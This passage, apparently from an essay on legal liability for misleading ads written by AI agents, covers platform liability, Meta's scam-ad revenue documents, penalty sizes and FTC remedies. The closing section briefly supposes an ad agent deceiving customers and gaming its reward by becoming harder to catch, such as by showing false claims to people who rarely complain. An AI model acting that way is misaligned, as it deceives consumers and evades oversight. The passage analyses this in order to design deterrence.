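- In *Calise v. Meta*, a judge let customers argue that Meta had broken a promise in its terms to take "appropriate action" against scams, according to Goldman (2025), in *Court Fetishizes Facebook’s TOS Statement That It Takes “Appropriate” Content Moderation Actions*. Seeborg rejected a similar argument in *Bouck*.

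If courts treat platforms as authors, competitors could also sue them directly for false advertising, as the lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter point out.

The EU's Digital Services Act protects companies that only host other people's content. Under a similar earlier law, the Court of Justice held in 2011 that eBay would lose this protection if it had helped sellers by optimizing how their offers looked or by promoting them. A platform that writes the ad would struggle to claim it was only a host.

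### What Meta's documents show about incentives

Platforms earn money from misleading ads as well as honest ones. In November 2025, Reuters published a report by Jeff Horwitz, included in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, on internal Meta documents. According to the documents, Meta projected in late 2024 that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10 percent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. It also estimated that users saw 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud, and that these ads brought in about $7 billion a year.

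Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95 percent certain that the advertiser was committing fraud. Suppose a platform weighs two mistakes, banning an honest advertiser and leaving a fraudulent one alone. It should ban when:

chance of fraud × cost of leaving a fraud alone > chance of honesty × cost of a wrongful ban

A 95 percent threshold makes sense only if one wrongful ban does as much harm as leaving 19 frauds alone (0.95 / 0.05). That is unlikely to be true for the public, though it might be for the platform, which loses a customer when it wrongly bans an advertiser and earns revenue when it leaves a fraud alone.

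Meta charged advertisers it suspected of fraud more to win an auction, which reduced the number of scam ads but raised the income from each one that ran. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that tests of this policy showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall. This counts against the idea that the policy was simply a way to make money from fraud.

The documents also show that Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion over scam ads, while the ads with the highest legal risk earned it $3.5 billion every six months. At that rate, it would earn back the largest expected fine in less than two months. In early 2025, Meta barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking steps that would cost more than 0.15 percent of revenue, or about $135 million over half a year.

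Stone said the documents "present a selective view". He said the 10 percent estimate was too broad because it included many legitimate ads, but he gave no updated figure. He also said the 0.15 percent was a projection, not a hard limit, and denied that Meta had a policy of acting only when forced. User reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months, and Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025. The replies in the report do not dispute the 95 percent threshold.

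A second Reuters investigation suggests that enforcement works when a platform funds it. In the second half of 2024, a special team at Meta cut banned ads from 19 to 9 percent of the company's Chinese ad revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16 percent. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary.

These documents are about criminals and banned goods, not a real shop that exaggerates. Fraud-detection software would probably never flag the boot maker. But the platform would have even less reason to turn away a paying advertiser that sells a real product.

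### How large must a penalty be?

The boot maker's false headline earned $200,000. If the chance that a regulator catches it is 5 percent, a penalty removes the expected gain only if:

0.05 × penalty > $200,000

The penalty, including any refunds, must therefore exceed $4 million. The table compares this with what regulators can impose.

| Power | Maximum fine | What it takes to reach $4 million |
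|---|---|---|
| FTC, for a first deceptive ad that breaks no specific rule | Normally none | Not possible |
| FTC, for breaking an order or a specific rule | $53,088 per violation (2025 figure) | 76 violations |
| CMA | 10 percent of worldwide turnover, or £300,000 if that is more | Turnover of $40 million |
| EU countries, in coordinated cross-border cases | At least 4 percent of turnover in the countries concerned | Turnover of $100 million there |
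| European Commission, against very large platforms under the Digital Services Act | 6 percent of worldwide turnover | Turnover of $67 million |

The American gap widened in 2021. The FTC used to go straight to federal court and ask for refunds, and it had won $1.27 billion that way from a payday lender. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the Supreme Court held unanimously that the provision the agency relied on only lets courts order a company to stop. To get refunds for an ordinary false claim, the FTC must now usually win an administrative case and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A company's state of mind can therefore affect whether customers get their money back, even though it doesn't affect whether the ad is deceptive. If an agent wrote the headline and nobody at the company read it, the false claim could look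 like an honest mistake.

The FTC can still obtain civil penalties in some cases. Amazon's settlement over Prime included a $1 billion civil penalty because a specific law covers online subscriptions. The FTC can also seek penalties from a company that knew from earlier decisions that its conduct was illegal, and in 2023 it sent notices about substantiation to some 670 companies to establish that knowledge. Private lawsuits and state authorities add to the risk, but not always by much. Kellogg's class action settlement came to less than 4 percent of the estimated revenue from its false claim.

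Counting each message as a violation could make the maximum fine very large for an agent that writes thousands of ads, but the actual fine may be much lower. In 1981 an appeals court upheld a $1.75 million penalty against Reader's Digest, which had broken an FTC order by mailing nearly 18 million simulated checks and similar items. Each mailing counted as a violation, and the penalty came to about 10 cents per item.

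Some companies also can't pay the judgments against them. Air AI, which sold conversational AI tools with false promises of earnings, faced an $18 million judgment in 2026, but its operators have to pay only $50,000, according to Everything PR News' *What Is Operation AI Comply?*

For small firms, catching more false ads is more realistic than raising fines. A boot maker with a turnover of $2 million faces a maximum CMA fine of £300,000, or about $400,000. At a 5 percent chance of detection, the expected fine is $20,000, a tenth of the $200,000 it gains from false ads. At a 50 percent chance, the expected fine would equal the gain. Very large fines may also lead firms to stop making useful, true claims for fear that an honest mistake would ruin them.

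### Deterring software

A fine deters people because they think about it beforehand. Managers may also fear a scandal or dislike deceiving customers, so they may behave well even when the expected fine is too small to deter them. An agent may have learned some reluctance to mislead, but Wei and colleagues found that training on results can erode it. Fines affect what an agent learns only if they affect its reward, and a fine that arrives two years later, after thousands of changes to the ads, gives it almost nothing to learn from.

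The boot maker could instead deduct $40 from the reward for every pair sold with an unsupported claim, which would cancel the profit. It should not reduce the deduction to reflect the small chance of being caught, because an agent could then raise its reward by becoming harder to catch, for example by showing false claims to people who rarely complain. Like Baidu's soft limits, a deduction would still let a claim run if it earned more than it cost. Blocking unsupported claims avoids both problems.

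An agent can also divide the risk without anyone planning it. Suppose it earns the $200,000 from 100 different headlines, each with an independent 5 percent chance of detection. If the regulator treats each headline as a separate case, it needs a penalty of more than $40,000 for each one it catches. But if catching one leads it to the log and so to all the others, the chance of catching the whole campaign is:

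1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4 percent

A total penalty of about $201,000 would then be enough. So requiring companies to keep the log and hand it over could do about as much as raising fines twentyfold.

But the boot maker in the example can't change the agent's reward, because the platform owns the agent. A fine gives the boot maker a reason to restrict the agent or switch it off, but the platform will keep the same reward for every other advertiser. To change that reward, the law has to make misleading ads costly for the platform too.
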